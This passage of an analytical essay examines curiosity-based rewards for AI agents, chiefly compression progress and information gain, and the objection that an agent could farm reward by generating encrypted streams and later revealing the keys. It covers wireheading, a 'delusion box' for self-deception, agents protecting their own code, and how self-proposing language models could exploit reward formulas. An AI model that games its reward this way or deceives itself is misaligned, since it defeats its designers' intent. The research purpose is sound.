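The same oddity arises in mathematics. An agent gets no reward for finding a pattern in prime numbers it computes internally, but it does get one if it first prints the primes and reads them back. The rule depends on how the data reached the agent, which any agent with a screen can change.

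### Data the agent caused does not count

A stricter designer could exclude all data that the agent caused. This rules out the screen and the device, but also experiments. Suppose the agent dropped 900 of the 1,000 apples in the earlier example and the other 100 fell from trees. Only those 100 now count. They take 20,000 bits to store raw and 6,500 with the law of gravity, so the reward for discovering the law drops from 139,500 bits to 13,500.

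Taken literally, the rule excludes almost all data. The agent controls where its camera points, so nearly every image would have been different if the agent had acted differently. The designer would have to separate choosing what to look at, such as opening one of Schmidhuber's red boxes, from making something to look at, such as building a cipher machine. Heating a piece of metal to see what colour it glows is hard to place, because the glow would not have occurred without the experimenter, but the law behind it was true all along.

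Wherever the designer draws the line, the agent needs a causal model that predicts what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. It has to learn this model from experience, and the model can be wrong. If the agent starts a device through a long chain of events and its model doesn't capture the chain, the stream counts as natural and earns the full reward. Two agents could also build devices for each other. Whether an agent caused the stream it receives would then depend on whether the other agent built its device because the first one did.

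*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* discusses a similar remedy for wireheading, in which an agent takes direct control of its reward signal. The remedy is to define the agent's goals in terms of its model of the environment instead of its raw inputs. This requires an accurate model, but the essay argues that agents with inaccurate models will run into much simpler trouble first. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself. This is a good answer for errors that hurt the agent, but an error about who caused a stream brings reward instead, so a controller that learns from reward will seek out such errors.

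### Paid for ruling out worlds

Under the third version, the agent earns reward for what it learns about the environment from the data, regardless of how the data arrived or who caused them. The fall of an apple that the agent dropped itself therefore counts, since it is evidence about gravity.

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent of this kind, whose goal is to explore its world entirely. The agent keeps a collection of hypotheses, each a possible environment ν, with a weight w_ν that says how probable the agent thinks it is. Its overall probability for an observation e is the weighted average

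ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e)

where ν(e) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to e. After seeing e, the agent multiplies each weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), so hypotheses that predicted e gain weight and the others lose it. In the theoretical versions, the hypotheses are all computable environments, and each starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity. Simple worlds thus start out more probable.

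The first knowledge-seeking agents assumed a deterministic world. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define the agent's utility for a history h as −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total starting weight of all programs consistent with h, so the agent gains by making observations that rule programs out. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a version in bits, in which the agent maximises the expected value of its surprise, −log₂ ξ(e).

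In a deterministic world, surprise is a good measure of learning. Every hypothesis gives each observation a probability of 1 or 0, so ξ(e) is the combined weight of the hypotheses that predicted e. If four equally probable hypotheses remain and two of them predicted what the agent saw, the surprise is one bit, and the agent has eliminated half of them.

### Why coin tosses pay

Suppose this agent watches someone toss a coin. None of its hypotheses is that the coin is random, because each one has to predict every toss. Many are in effect long lists of results. After any number of tosses, some of the surviving lists continue with heads and others with tails, so each toss eliminates about half of them by weight and earns the agent about one bit. The lists never run out, because programs can contain lists of any length.

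If the world really followed a fixed list, as the agent assumes, the agent would be right that it was learning the list. But the source can be any noisy screen, and watching it earns as much reward as watching anything can. Orseau acknowledged in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever. Schmidhuber's 1990 agent had the same weakness.

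### Subtracting the noise

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this by letting hypotheses be random and rewarding the agent for information gain, the change in its probabilities over hypotheses. For a single observation, the expected information gain is

Σ w_ν Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e)/ξ(e)]

where the first sum runs over hypotheses and the second over possible observations. If every hypothesis gives e the same probability, then ν(e) equals ξ(e), the logarithm is zero, and the observation earns nothing, however surprising it is.

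Suppose an agent thinks a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, with equal probability. It expects heads with probability 0.75. The expected surprise of the first toss is 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 bits are information about which coin it is. The other 0.5 bits are the average noise that would remain if the agent knew which coin it had. Suppose the coin is fair and tails soon comes up. This rules out the two-headed coin, so further tosses teach the agent nothing. After 1,000 tosses, an agent rewarded for surprise has collected 1,001 bits, and one rewarded for information gain has collected one bit.

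That single bit was all there was to learn. Aslanides, in an online introduction to these agents, writes the reward as the entropy of the weights before the observation minus their entropy afterwards. Entropy measures here how uncertain the agent is about which hypothesis is true. When the agent adds up its rewards over a life, all the intermediate entropies cancel, as the compressed sizes did for compression progress. The total cannot exceed the uncertainty the agent began with. The ceiling for compression progress, by contrast, rises by about one bit with every bit the agent observes. (If the hypotheses include all computable environments, the starting uncertainty is infinite and sets no lifetime limit, but what the agent can learn from any one device is still limited.)

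Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. They also show that it avoids inescapable traps. An information seeker gains nothing from a trap where every observation is the same, because nothing there would change its beliefs. Orseau points out that an agent whose only goal was to predict everything that happens could jump into such a trap and predict correctly from then on, much like the agent that stays in the dark room.

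### What a stream is worth to an information seeker

Suppose the agent built the generator and knows its code, but the 256-bit key comes from a chip it has not read. All 2²⁵⁶ possible keys are equally likely, so the agent's uncertainty is 256 bits. An ideal learner with unlimited computing time checks every key against the stream as it arrives. Each bit eliminates about half of the remaining keys, so after about 260 bits, probably only the right one is left. The rest of the million-bit stream is then predictable, and the agent gets no reward from it or from the disclosure of the key. Its total reward is 256 bits, which it could have obtained by reading the chip.

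The rewards for a million observed bits, worked out from the definitions, are:

| Agent | Pseudorandom stream, 256-bit key | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded compressor, rewarded for compression progress | 999,744 | 0 |
| Ideal learner that assumes a deterministic world, rewarded for surprise | about 256 | about 1,000,000 |
| Ideal learner that allows randomness, rewarded for information gain | at most about 256 | close to 0 |

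In general, a stream of L bits generated from an n-bit seed gives the bounded compressor a reward of about L bits and the ideal information seeker at most about n bits.

The ideal information seeker may earn less than n because its reward depends on how it treats the key. If it treats each possible key as a separate hypothesis about the device, it learns 256 bits. If it holds the single hypothesis that the chip picks keys at random, the key is noise, like a coin toss, and it earns nothing. The universal collection contains hypotheses of both sorts. As the agent goes through more rounds with fresh keys, the only alternatives to randomness that remain are programs containing longer and longer lists of keys. Their combined weight shrinks, so the reward per round falls towards zero.

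The ideal learner is not computable. Leike and Hutter prove that policies close to the best are limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, but without signaling when it has. The limit of n can still hold for a bounded learner. (The following calculation is original.) Suppose a bounded learner gives a starting weight of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ to each possible key and cannot search through them. While the stream arrives, it treats the bits as coin tosses and earns nothing. When the key is disclosed, the learner tests that one hypothesis, finds that the key reproduces the stream exactly, and moves nearly all its weight there. This increase in weight earns it about 256 bits, whether the stream had a thousand bits or a trillion.

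This depends on what the probabilities describe. Schmidhuber describes a system from 1995 whose curiosity reward was also a relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, but it compared the probabilities of possible next events before and after new observations. If an agent with that kind of reward rescored its stored stream after the disclosure, a million predictions would go from a probability of one half to certainty, at one bit each, so the reward would again be about a million bits.

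The key also still has value if the reward counts information about hypotheses. Newton's law took 500 bits to write down in the apple example, so discovering it would be worth about 500 bits to a learner that weights hypotheses by their length. Two 256-bit keys would be worth slightly more. Information gain removes the exaggeration, but it still rewards learning the key as much as learning any other fact about the world of the same length.

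### Going back to work

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that an information seeker has no conflict between exploring and using what it knows, because exploring is its whole purpose. For agents with other goals, Lattimore designed BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter describe. BayesExp checks how much information it could expect to gain over a certain number of future steps. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold, it explores for that many steps, and otherwise it takes one step towards external reward. The threshold shrinks over time, but under suitable assumptions about how the agent discounts the future, the fraction of its time spent exploring still falls to zero.

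The same rule would fail if it measured compression progress. A device that uses a new key each round always offers nearly a million bits of progress, so the expected gain would never fall below the threshold and the agent would never go back to work. Schmidhuber expects the reward for learning to fade once nothing new remains to be learned, and this is more likely to hold with information gain.

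### A box that rewrites the agent's inputs

Ring and Orseau designed a thought experiment to find out which of four kinds of agent would deceive themselves. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At every step, the agent takes an ordinary action and sends the box a program. The box applies the program to whatever comes from the world and passes the result to the agent. At first it passes everything on unchanged.

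- **A reward seeker** receives its reward as part of its input. It programs the box to replace that part with the maximum reward. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it starts using the box at the latest when it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. It can leave the rest of its input intact, so it need not lose sight of the world.
- **A goal seeker** has a goal defined by what it observes. It has the box show it the shortest sequence of observations that would count as success.
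- **A prediction seeker** is rewarded for predicting its next input correctly. It programs the box to show something completely predictable and blinds itself to the world.
- **A knowledge seeker** does not keep using the box. It already knows the program it sent, so the output can't rule out any world that contains such a box. To rule out more, it has to look at the world behind the box.

Ring and Orseau present these conclusions as "statements" supported by "arguments", with proofs where they could give them. Their statement about the knowledge seeker concerns an agent that already knows which environment it is in, and they expect a learning agent to come to behave similarly.

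An agent rewarded for compression progress is not among the four, but one can work out what it would do. It would earn little from a box that only ran a generator with a chosen seed, because the program is an action and the action record would contain the seed. But if the box has some memory and the world contains a source of noise, the agent can program the box to take 256 bits of the noise, hide them, show a stream generated from them for ten seconds, and then show the 256 bits. The agent knows the program but doesn't know the seed until the end, and it earns 999,744 bits. The knowledge seeker gains nothing from this, because the box only processes what the world sent, and processing adds no information about the world.

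Orseau said in the interview that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would introduce. This is true of an agent that knows everything that follows from what it knows, but a bounded agent can write a program without knowing what it will output. A bounded agent's protection against faked knowledge therefore has to come from how it counts what it learns.

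### The computer is part of the world

So far we have treated the agent as separate from its environment. Orseau calls the usual framework dualist, because it places the process that chooses the agent's actions outside the environment, like a mind separate from the physical world. But a real agent is a program running on a computer, and the computer is part of the world. Orseau and Ring therefore proposed a different starting point, which they call space-time embedded intelligence. They take a realistic environment containing a block of memory and ask which initial contents of that block would lead to the best expected future.

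If the agent's computer is part of the world, facts about the computer are facts about the environment. An agent that discovers that its memory chips fail when they get hot has learned something true and useful. If the designer treated the computer as outside the environment and refused to reward such discoveries, the agent would have no curiosity about the computer it depends on to exist. In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and change the agent's code. They argue that, under some simplifying conditions, a reward seeker with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive with its code intact. The knowledge seeker still explores, but the threat of death makes it more timid. Both agents would want to know what could alter their code.

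If the agent's memory is part of the environment, the agent could also collect reward by learning a key, erasing it and learning it again. If the reward is the fall in the agent's uncertainty, erasing the key loses 256 bits and relearning it regains them, so the cycle yields no net reward. This holds only if the agent notices the loss when it happens. Orseau thinks that an agent would generally find it difficult to tell that the environment had altered its memory. A reward based on relative entropy has a further weakness because it is never negative, so it rewards relearning without penalizing forgetting.

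What a memory cell holds after a program runs is also a fact about the environment. A bounded agent may not know whether cell 15 will hold a 0 or a 1, and it learns one bit when it looks. If it treats each bit of a million-bit pseudorandom stream as a separate question about its computer, it will count a million bits of information, as the deterministic learner did with coin tosses. An ideal agent would see that all the answers follow from the program and a 256-bit key. A bounded agent given the key can see this too, but only after it has collected the reward.

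## What have learning systems done with endless learnable material?

No experiment bearing on the farming objection shows an agent farming compression progress by itself. A direct test would reward an agent for compression progress, give it a computer and a source of unpredictable keys, and measure how much of its time it came to spend generating streams and reading their keys late. The nearest experiments each cover one part of this setup. Some researchers have trained neural networks on the output of random number generators. Others have let learners use their own progress to choose among many easy task variations, or have rewarded language models for inventing exercises of the right difficulty.

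### Generators that a network can learn

One of the simplest generators, the linear congruential generator, computes each number from the one before:

x(t+1) = (a · x(t) + c) mod m

Here "mod m" means the remainder after division by m, the modulus. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence that starts at 1 continues 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and so on through all sixteen values. The order looks jumbled, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat the pattern 1, 0, 3, 2. In general, if m is a power of two and the sequence visits every value, the k-th lowest binary digit of the values repeats every 2ᵏ steps.

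Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next number in such sequences. The test sequences used values of a and c that the network had not seen in training, so it had to infer the rule from the numbers in front of it. When training and test shared the same modulus, a two-layer network reached 100 per cent accuracy for moduli up to 2³², about 4.3 billion. The quantity of numbers it needed to see before it could predict accurately grew as about the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus sixteen times larger required about twice as many. When the test moduli were new, the networks needed at least three layers and managed moduli up to 65,536.

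The researchers also found that a network trained on one modulus had discovered the repeating binary digits. It looked back 2ᵏ steps, copied the k lowest digits, and used other earlier numbers to work out the rest. It first learned to copy sequences that repeated within its view, and later, quite suddenly, to predict those that did not. For an agent rewarded for compression progress, that sudden step would bring one large reward, as learning any new kind of rule would.

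Permuted congruential generators run a linear congruential generator internally, but scramble the digits of each number and output only some of them. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, uses one by default. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, found that transformers could also predict small versions of these generators. With a modulus of 2¹⁶, a network trained on a single variant was almost perfect after seeing 128 numbers, and one trained on a mixture of variants exceeded 90 per cent accuracy after 512. In a related test, a network saw only the top binary digit of each number from a plain congruential generator. By the 256th number, it predicted the next digit correctly 95 per cent of the time.

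The difficulty rises faster than for the plain generators. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, the network had to see about ½√m numbers, which is 1,024 for a modulus of 2²². Above a certain size, it also failed to learn without help. Trained directly on a modulus of 2²⁰, it was still at 4 per cent accuracy after 75,000 training steps. It succeeded when the researchers started with a network already trained on a modulus of 2¹⁸ and mixed in a few easier sequences. A stream that looks like noise to a learner can therefore become learnable after practice on simpler, related streams. An agent could exploit this by making itself a series of increasingly difficult generators. Each would give a reward once and take more training than the last.

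Once the compressor has learned the family, the agent could also earn less by disclosing the numbers that define a particular stream. (The following calculation is original.) With a modulus of 2²² and outputs of 11 bits, a million-bit stream contains about 91,000 numbers. A compressor that has not learned the family stores them all raw, so disclosure earns about a million bits. A trained network encodes the first 1,024 numbers at nearly full length, which takes about 11,000 bits. If it then stayed at 90 per cent accuracy and spread its errors evenly over the other possible values, the rest would take about 141,000 bits. Disclosure would then earn about 150,000 bits, or less if the network were more accurate.

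However, the length cost also counts the network, which is far longer than the generator's few lines of code. The network Tao and Barkeshli used for this modulus has 52 million parameters, which take up 832 million bits at 16 bits each. It would have to save its 850,000 bits on each of nearly 1,000 streams before it shortened the record.

NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state. If the square-root rule held that far, a long extrapolation from 2²², the network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers. At Schmidhuber's estimate of human data rates, observing that many would take about two million lifetimes. Yet Tao and Barkeshli cite an earlier attack that recovers this generator's state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack requires knowing the multiplier and the scrambling rule, which an agent that built the generator would know.

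Researchers have had partial success with the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) reports that a transformer predicted the generator's 8-bit and 12-bit outputs with an accuracy of 0.7 to 0.8, far above chance. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) describes another network for the same generator. Its weights showed that it used only the values 624, 623 and 227 places back, the same three that the generator's formula uses. The network had learned the formula, but was no faster than using the formula directly.

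### Ciphers and long loops

These generators were designed for speed and good statistics, not secrecy. Networks have achieved much less against ciphers. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) builds on 2019 work by the cryptographer Aron Gohr, who trained networks to recognise pairs of encrypted messages whose originals differed in a chosen way. The networks could do this after seven of the 22 rounds of scrambling in SPECK32/64, a small cipher, and they helped to recover keys after eleven. Gohr's task was also easier than predicting a stream, because the network only had to tell real pairs from random ones.

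Learning theory suggests that larger networks will not close this gap. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can learn a family of pseudorandom functions. This holds whatever form the learner's hypotheses take, and even if the learner can choose which inputs to see outputs for. The assumptions are unproved, as are those behind Finzi and colleagues' proofs about generators. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work, so their results weaken the farming scheme for an agent with a poor generator but do not address the critics' version, which uses a cipher such as AES.

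A network can also get stuck on data that contain no secret. The Collatz rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) reports experiments in which transformers had to predict the result of many steps at once. With the best ways of writing the numbers, they were almost always right. But every network, however accurate, had learned only the inputs for which the loops in the calculation repeat few times. The networks had trouble learning how long each loop should run, not doing the arithmetic. An agent that made itself such data would earn a reward for each class of inputs it mastered, then no more until it found a way to handle longer loops.

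### Learners that follow their own progress

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching a noisy screen, but a learner that follows its own progress avoids this. The farming objection is that such a learner could still collect reward by making progress on useless material.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tested how much such material distracts a learner. It used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which a player collects materials and makes tools, and some tasks are prerequisites for others. The researchers counted 15 tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring ones, which were numerical repeats such as "collect N wood" for N from 2 to 10, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. The training program favours tasks that show learning progress, meaning a recent change in the agent's success rate. It detects this change by comparing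 a fast and a slow moving average of the success rate on each task.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing the next task to practise. The third combined learning progress with a language model, GPT-3, which judged from the agent's existing skills which tasks a person would find interesting. The program then cut the chance of practising a boring task to a thousandth. These are the medians over ten runs of 100 million time steps, where an agent counts as having learned a task if it succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time:

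| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned, out of 105 interesting or boring | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and judged interest | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The easy variations distracted the agent that followed learning progress alone. Whenever its success rate on one of these repeats changed, the program had it practise that task more, although doing so added little to the agent's range. About 46 of the 55 tasks it learned were repeats. Still, following progress worked much better than choosing tasks at random, and the agent did not practise the repeats indefinitely. The agent that hardly practised the repeats learned more of them, about 68, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect it seven times.

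Zhang and colleagues got the same ranking with other kinds of distraction. In one variant, each boring task combined two interesting ones. In another, the boring tasks were existing tasks under different names, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". In BabyAI, a small grid world with 1,364 tasks, the three methods learned one, four and eight tasks.

These experiments measure lost time, and the loss was modest. The researchers wrote the list of tasks and decided which were boring. The list was finite, so an agent that worked through the repeats would eventually run out. The agent also could not add tasks of its own.

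### Mostly impossible goals

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model of 248 million parameters on a much larger set of goals, in a text game called Little-Zoo. The player can pick up objects, grow plants, feed plants to herbivores to make them grow, and then feed carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible because something they required was missing from the scene. Another 16 per cent, the easiest, only asked the player to pick something up. The hardest goals, which involved carnivores, made up 0.1 per cent.

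Measuring progress separately on each of 25,000 goals takes too long. MAGELLAN therefore trains a copy of the language model to estimate the agent's success rate on any goal from its wording, and measures progress by comparing this estimate with an earlier version's. When the agent gets better at one goal, the estimates for similarly worded goals change too. After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined goal groups to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time in every category. Choosing goals at random and tracking progress on each goal separately did not reach that level. A method that used expert groups learned faster, mainly because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once.

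The most relevant result for farming comes from goals that the agent had never practised. The agent could already do nearly all of the new goals that involved picking something up, but the method that tracked each goal separately predicted failure, with an average error of 0.98 in its estimate of the success rate. MAGELLAN's error was 0.01. A method that treats every variation as a new goal can count old skills as fresh progress, so an endless supply of variations would look like endless progress. A method that generalises across goals correctly estimates that the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

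MAGELLAN would not stop encrypt and reveal if the agent's reward were compression progress. For the goal "explain the next stream once its key is known", the agent always succeeds after a round or two, so its progress in success rate falls to zero, but its reward is still 999,744 saved bits per round. Measuring progress as a rise in skill removes this repeated reward, and so does PowerPlay's requirement that the old solver fail at a new task.

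Both OMNI and MAGELLAN use the absolute change in success rate, so that they return to tasks the agent is forgetting. This is sensible for choosing what to practise, but if it were used as a reward, the agent would gain from forgetting a skill and again from relearning it.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that methods of this type rank tasks mainly by the size of recent progress, but in their proofs size hardly matters compared with how recent the progress was. They also say that learning to predict one's own progress is hard because the quantity being predicted changes as the learner improves, and each measurement of true progress may need a whole phase of training. Gaven and colleagues used small models in a controlled test and advise against generalising their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

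### Language models that set their own exercises

In the experiments so far, people supplied the tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model invent its own. The same model sets programming exercises as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from its inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code, so the correct answer does not depend on the model's own answer.

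The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To score a proposed exercise, the system has the solver attempt it several times and measures the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer earns one minus that share, or nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding tasks the solver can learn from, because trivial and impossible ones teach it little.

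What the proposer should aim for follows from the formula. (The calculations here are original, and eight attempts is an assumed number.) If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The first term is the average share of failures, and the second removes cases where all eight attempts fail. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such systems, discusses a different score, p(1 − p), which is highest when the solve rate p is one half.

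| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected reward under the Absolute Zero rule | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the solver makes eight attempts at each exercise, the Absolute Zero rule rewards the proposer most for exercises that the solver gets right about 26 per cent of the time.

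Both scores measure how hard an exercise is now, not whether the solver improves. This allows a problem like the noisy screen. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles its input through thousands of steps and returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. The solver can read the program but cannot carry out that many steps, so it guesses and is right a quarter of the time. The proposer's expected reward is 0.65, almost exactly the maximum. It can change the input and collect the same reward again for as long as the solver has no shortcut. The solver learns nothing from these exercises. The formula permits this, but Zhao and colleagues do not report their models doing it.

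The possible reward is small compared with encrypt and reveal. The proposer gets less than 1 for an exercise however much data its program produces, so there is no reason to make long streams. If an exercise has a learnable pattern, the reward stops once the solver has learned it, because the solve rate rises to 100 per cent.

The same model proposes and solves the exercises. If it maximised the equally weighted sum of its two rewards, the average total would be 1 for any exercise that at least one attempt solved, so a trivial exercise would be rewarded as much as a demanding one. Training avoids this by giving each response only the reward for the role in which the model produced it.

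### Transfer, contrivance and collapse

Training on the exercises did improve the models' performance outside programming. After training only on programming exercises it had generated itself, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.9 points higher on average on mathematics tests, and a version specialised in code gained 15.2 points. Code models trained in the usual way, on exercises collected by experts, gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger code models had larger overall gains, at 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

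This is the best evidence that a system can make its own learning material and benefit from it outside its own games. But the models started with a great deal of human knowledge, because they had already been trained on text and code written by people. The designers also added two safeguards that the reward formula does not provide. They guarded against repetition by showing the proposer some of its past exercises and telling it to write different ones. The system also discarded code that did not run properly.

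There is less evidence on how the exercises change over training. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) describes a related system in which the training program chose the tasks on which the model's results varied most. For pass-or-fail tasks, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of passing, so this amounts to the same preference for medium difficulty. As training went on, the selected math problems needed more solution steps and the selected tool-use tasks needed more tool calls, so the curriculum became harder without anyone setting the order. However, the number of steps doesn't show whether a problem is deeper or just contrived and needlessly long.

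*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* treats this as a weakness of the scores. A solve rate of one half identifies tasks at the edge of the solver's ability but doesn't show whether they are new or varied. The survey recommends also tracking the spread of solve rates, how similar tasks are to one another and to the initial set, and the share of proposals rejected as invalid or nearly duplicate. Some newer systems have the proposer write exercises from a collection of documents. Researchers can then check which documents it uses, and a proposer that keeps returning to a few of them is probably repeating similar exercises. Using documents this way resembles requiring that data come from the environment, with the documents taking the environment's place.

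Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that a language model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output suffers model collapse, a progressive loss of quality. Absolute Zero guards against one cause of this because its interpreter checks every answer, so the solver never earns a reward for repeating the proposer's mistakes. But running the code shows only that an answer is correct, so a proposer could turn to pointless programs and still pass every check.

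## Can a reward tell worthwhile patterns from pointless ones?

Compression progress, like the interpreter in Absolute Zero, does not measure whether a pattern is worth learning. The formula rewards an agent equally for a bit saved by decoding streams from its own device and a bit saved by learning the law of gravity. Calling the device a loophole requires a standard of worth that the formula leaves out.

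### Is it a fault to make one's own patterns?

Schmidhuber (2010) sets two conditions for interest: the data must contain a pattern, and the observer must not know it yet but be able to learn it. Neither condition depends on who made the data. Pure mathematics is the clearest example of worthwhile self-made data. Mathematicians choose their axioms, and everything they prove follows from that choice, much as a stream follows from its generator and seed. If data were worthless just because the finder had made them, much of mathematics would be worthless too.

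A decoded stream also meets both conditions, so Yudkowsky's objection must be about something other than the stream's origin. In the Stanford talk that MIRI transcribed, he compares the device with a machine whose programmers want it to produce smiles. While the machine is weak, it can only do this by making people happy. Once it has more options, it covers the galaxies with tiny molecular smiley faces. He calls this edge instantiation, meaning that a strong enough search for the highest score tends to end at an extreme of the available options.

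A defender of compression progress could accept the result and hold that decoding streams is a good life for a machine, but would then need another reason to want compression progress. Schmidhuber recommended the goal by pointing out that it would lead to science and art, which people already value. If the device scores higher than both, those examples no longer support his recommendation.

A reader of Yudkowsky's talk raised a milder objection online, saying he still felt that compressing environmental data had some value in itself, though less than other things he cared about. Another reader replied that this is compatible with the criticism, just as someone can want more gold without wanting a universe made entirely of gold. On this view, compression progress is a reasonable sign of worthwhile activity as long as nobody searches too hard for ways to maximise it.

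### Is it wireheading?

Wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, is named after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their brains. On the forum where the AES-key game appeared, one commenter called wireheading a huge unsolved philosophical problem and doubted that Schmidhuber had to answer objections based on it.

The game's author replied that his game fits Schmidhuber's theory without being wireheading, and that nobody would enjoy playing it.

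His reply seems right about the classification. If the designer moved the reward calculation into a sealed machine that the agent could not touch, and the machine measured both description lengths correctly, an agent that had been writing large numbers into its reward register would lose all of that reward. An agent with a key device would lose nothing, because its reward was always the correct result of the formula. Protecting the signal does not help in that case because the fault is in what the formula measures.

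The two cases are still similar, because in both the agent sets up a source of reward that its designer did not have in mind. One reader blamed this on the agent being part of the world it observes, which lets it set up its own inputs. That is a fair description of how the device works, but it applies equally to a chemist who sets up an experiment.

### A theory of people and a goal for machines

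Schmidhuber (2007) postulates that intelligent agents "function or should function" in the way he describes, which combines a claim about people with advice for designers. The key device has different implications for the claim and the advice.

If the claim is about people, the evidence is what people enjoy. Almost nobody would enjoy the AES-key game, but Schmidhuber's theory predicts this, so the game is a weaker counterexample than it looks. In his theory, an observer's pleasure depends on the progress of that observer's own compressor. A person who learns an AES key cannot run the cipher in his head, so the terabytes look as random to him as before, and only his computer can compress them.

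A fairer test would use a cipher that people can solve themselves. Some newspapers print short quotations in which each letter stands for another, with a new substitution every day, and some readers solve them for years. This is roughly the forum game on a human scale, and it gives Schmidhuber some support. But the solver also gets a readable sentence, and the puzzles probably would not last if they decoded to random letters. The New Atlantis (2009) objected similarly to his talk that people admire a fractal for its visible form and do not feel the same awe at the short equation behind it.

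In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks qualifies the theory as an account of people in two ways: they care about some data more than others, and they prefer experiences that limit how fast they can make progress, such as a painting that has to be understood part by part. A disclosed key satisfies neither preference, since it provides its entire compression saving at once and concerns nothing anyone cares about.

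What people enjoy matters less if compression progress is a machine's goal. A machine can run the cipher, so it makes the progress that a human player misses, and it need not find the streams dull. The designer has to decide whether the resulting behaviour is what he wanted and, if not, how to change the reward. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about such changes. In his smile example, the programmers forbid the machine to give people heroin, so it makes their brains produce opiates instead. He calls this the nearest unblocked strategy, and the remedies that follow can be checked against this problem.

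### Rewarding only new rules

Each fresh key belongs to a generator the agent already knows. A designer could therefore split the agent's encoding of its history into rules and details, and reward only progress in the rules. This uses the two-part description, in which the model is a finite set A of strings that contains the data x, and the details are a number that picks x out of the set. The total length is

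K(A) + log #A

where K(A) is the length of the shortest program that lists the set and #A is the number of strings in it. For an encrypted stream, the set is every stream the generator can produce from a 256-bit key. The generator's 5,000 bits are the model, and the key is the detail.

To apply the idea, the designer must distinguish savings due to a new rule from savings due to new details under an old rule. One method (an original suggestion) is to give the old compressor the new details too and reward only the new compressor's additional savings.

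| What the agent learns | Total bits saved | Bits the old rules could save, given the details | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generator and its first key | 994,744 | 0 | 994,744 |
| A fresh key for the same generator | 999,744 | 999,744 | 0 |
| The law of gravity, from 1,000 falls | 139,500 | 0 | 139,500 |

Over 100 rounds the agent's reward drops from 99,969,400 bits to 994,744.

The same rule would withhold reward from some discoveries that people value. In the 1840s astronomers explained small deviations in the orbit of Uranus by using Newton's existing law to work out the position of an unseen planet, Neptune. In terms of the table, they found a handful of numbers that shortened an old record under an old rule, as happens when a key arrives. An agent rewarded only for rules would also have no reason to map a coastline or measure the mass of the moon.

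The boundary between rule and detail is also open to dispute. If the old compressor can run any program it is given, a program for Newton's law can count as a detail. The old compressor could then compress the data as well as the new one does, and the agent would never earn a reward. The designer can avoid this only by deciding in advance which kinds of detail the old compressor may use.

### Sophistication

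Where the model ends is hard to settle in theory, because information can always be moved from the details into the model without changing the total length of the description. Writing one bit of the key into the model halves the set of possible streams, so the model gets one bit longer and the details one bit shorter. A model that contains the entire key therefore gives as short a description as one that contains only the generator.

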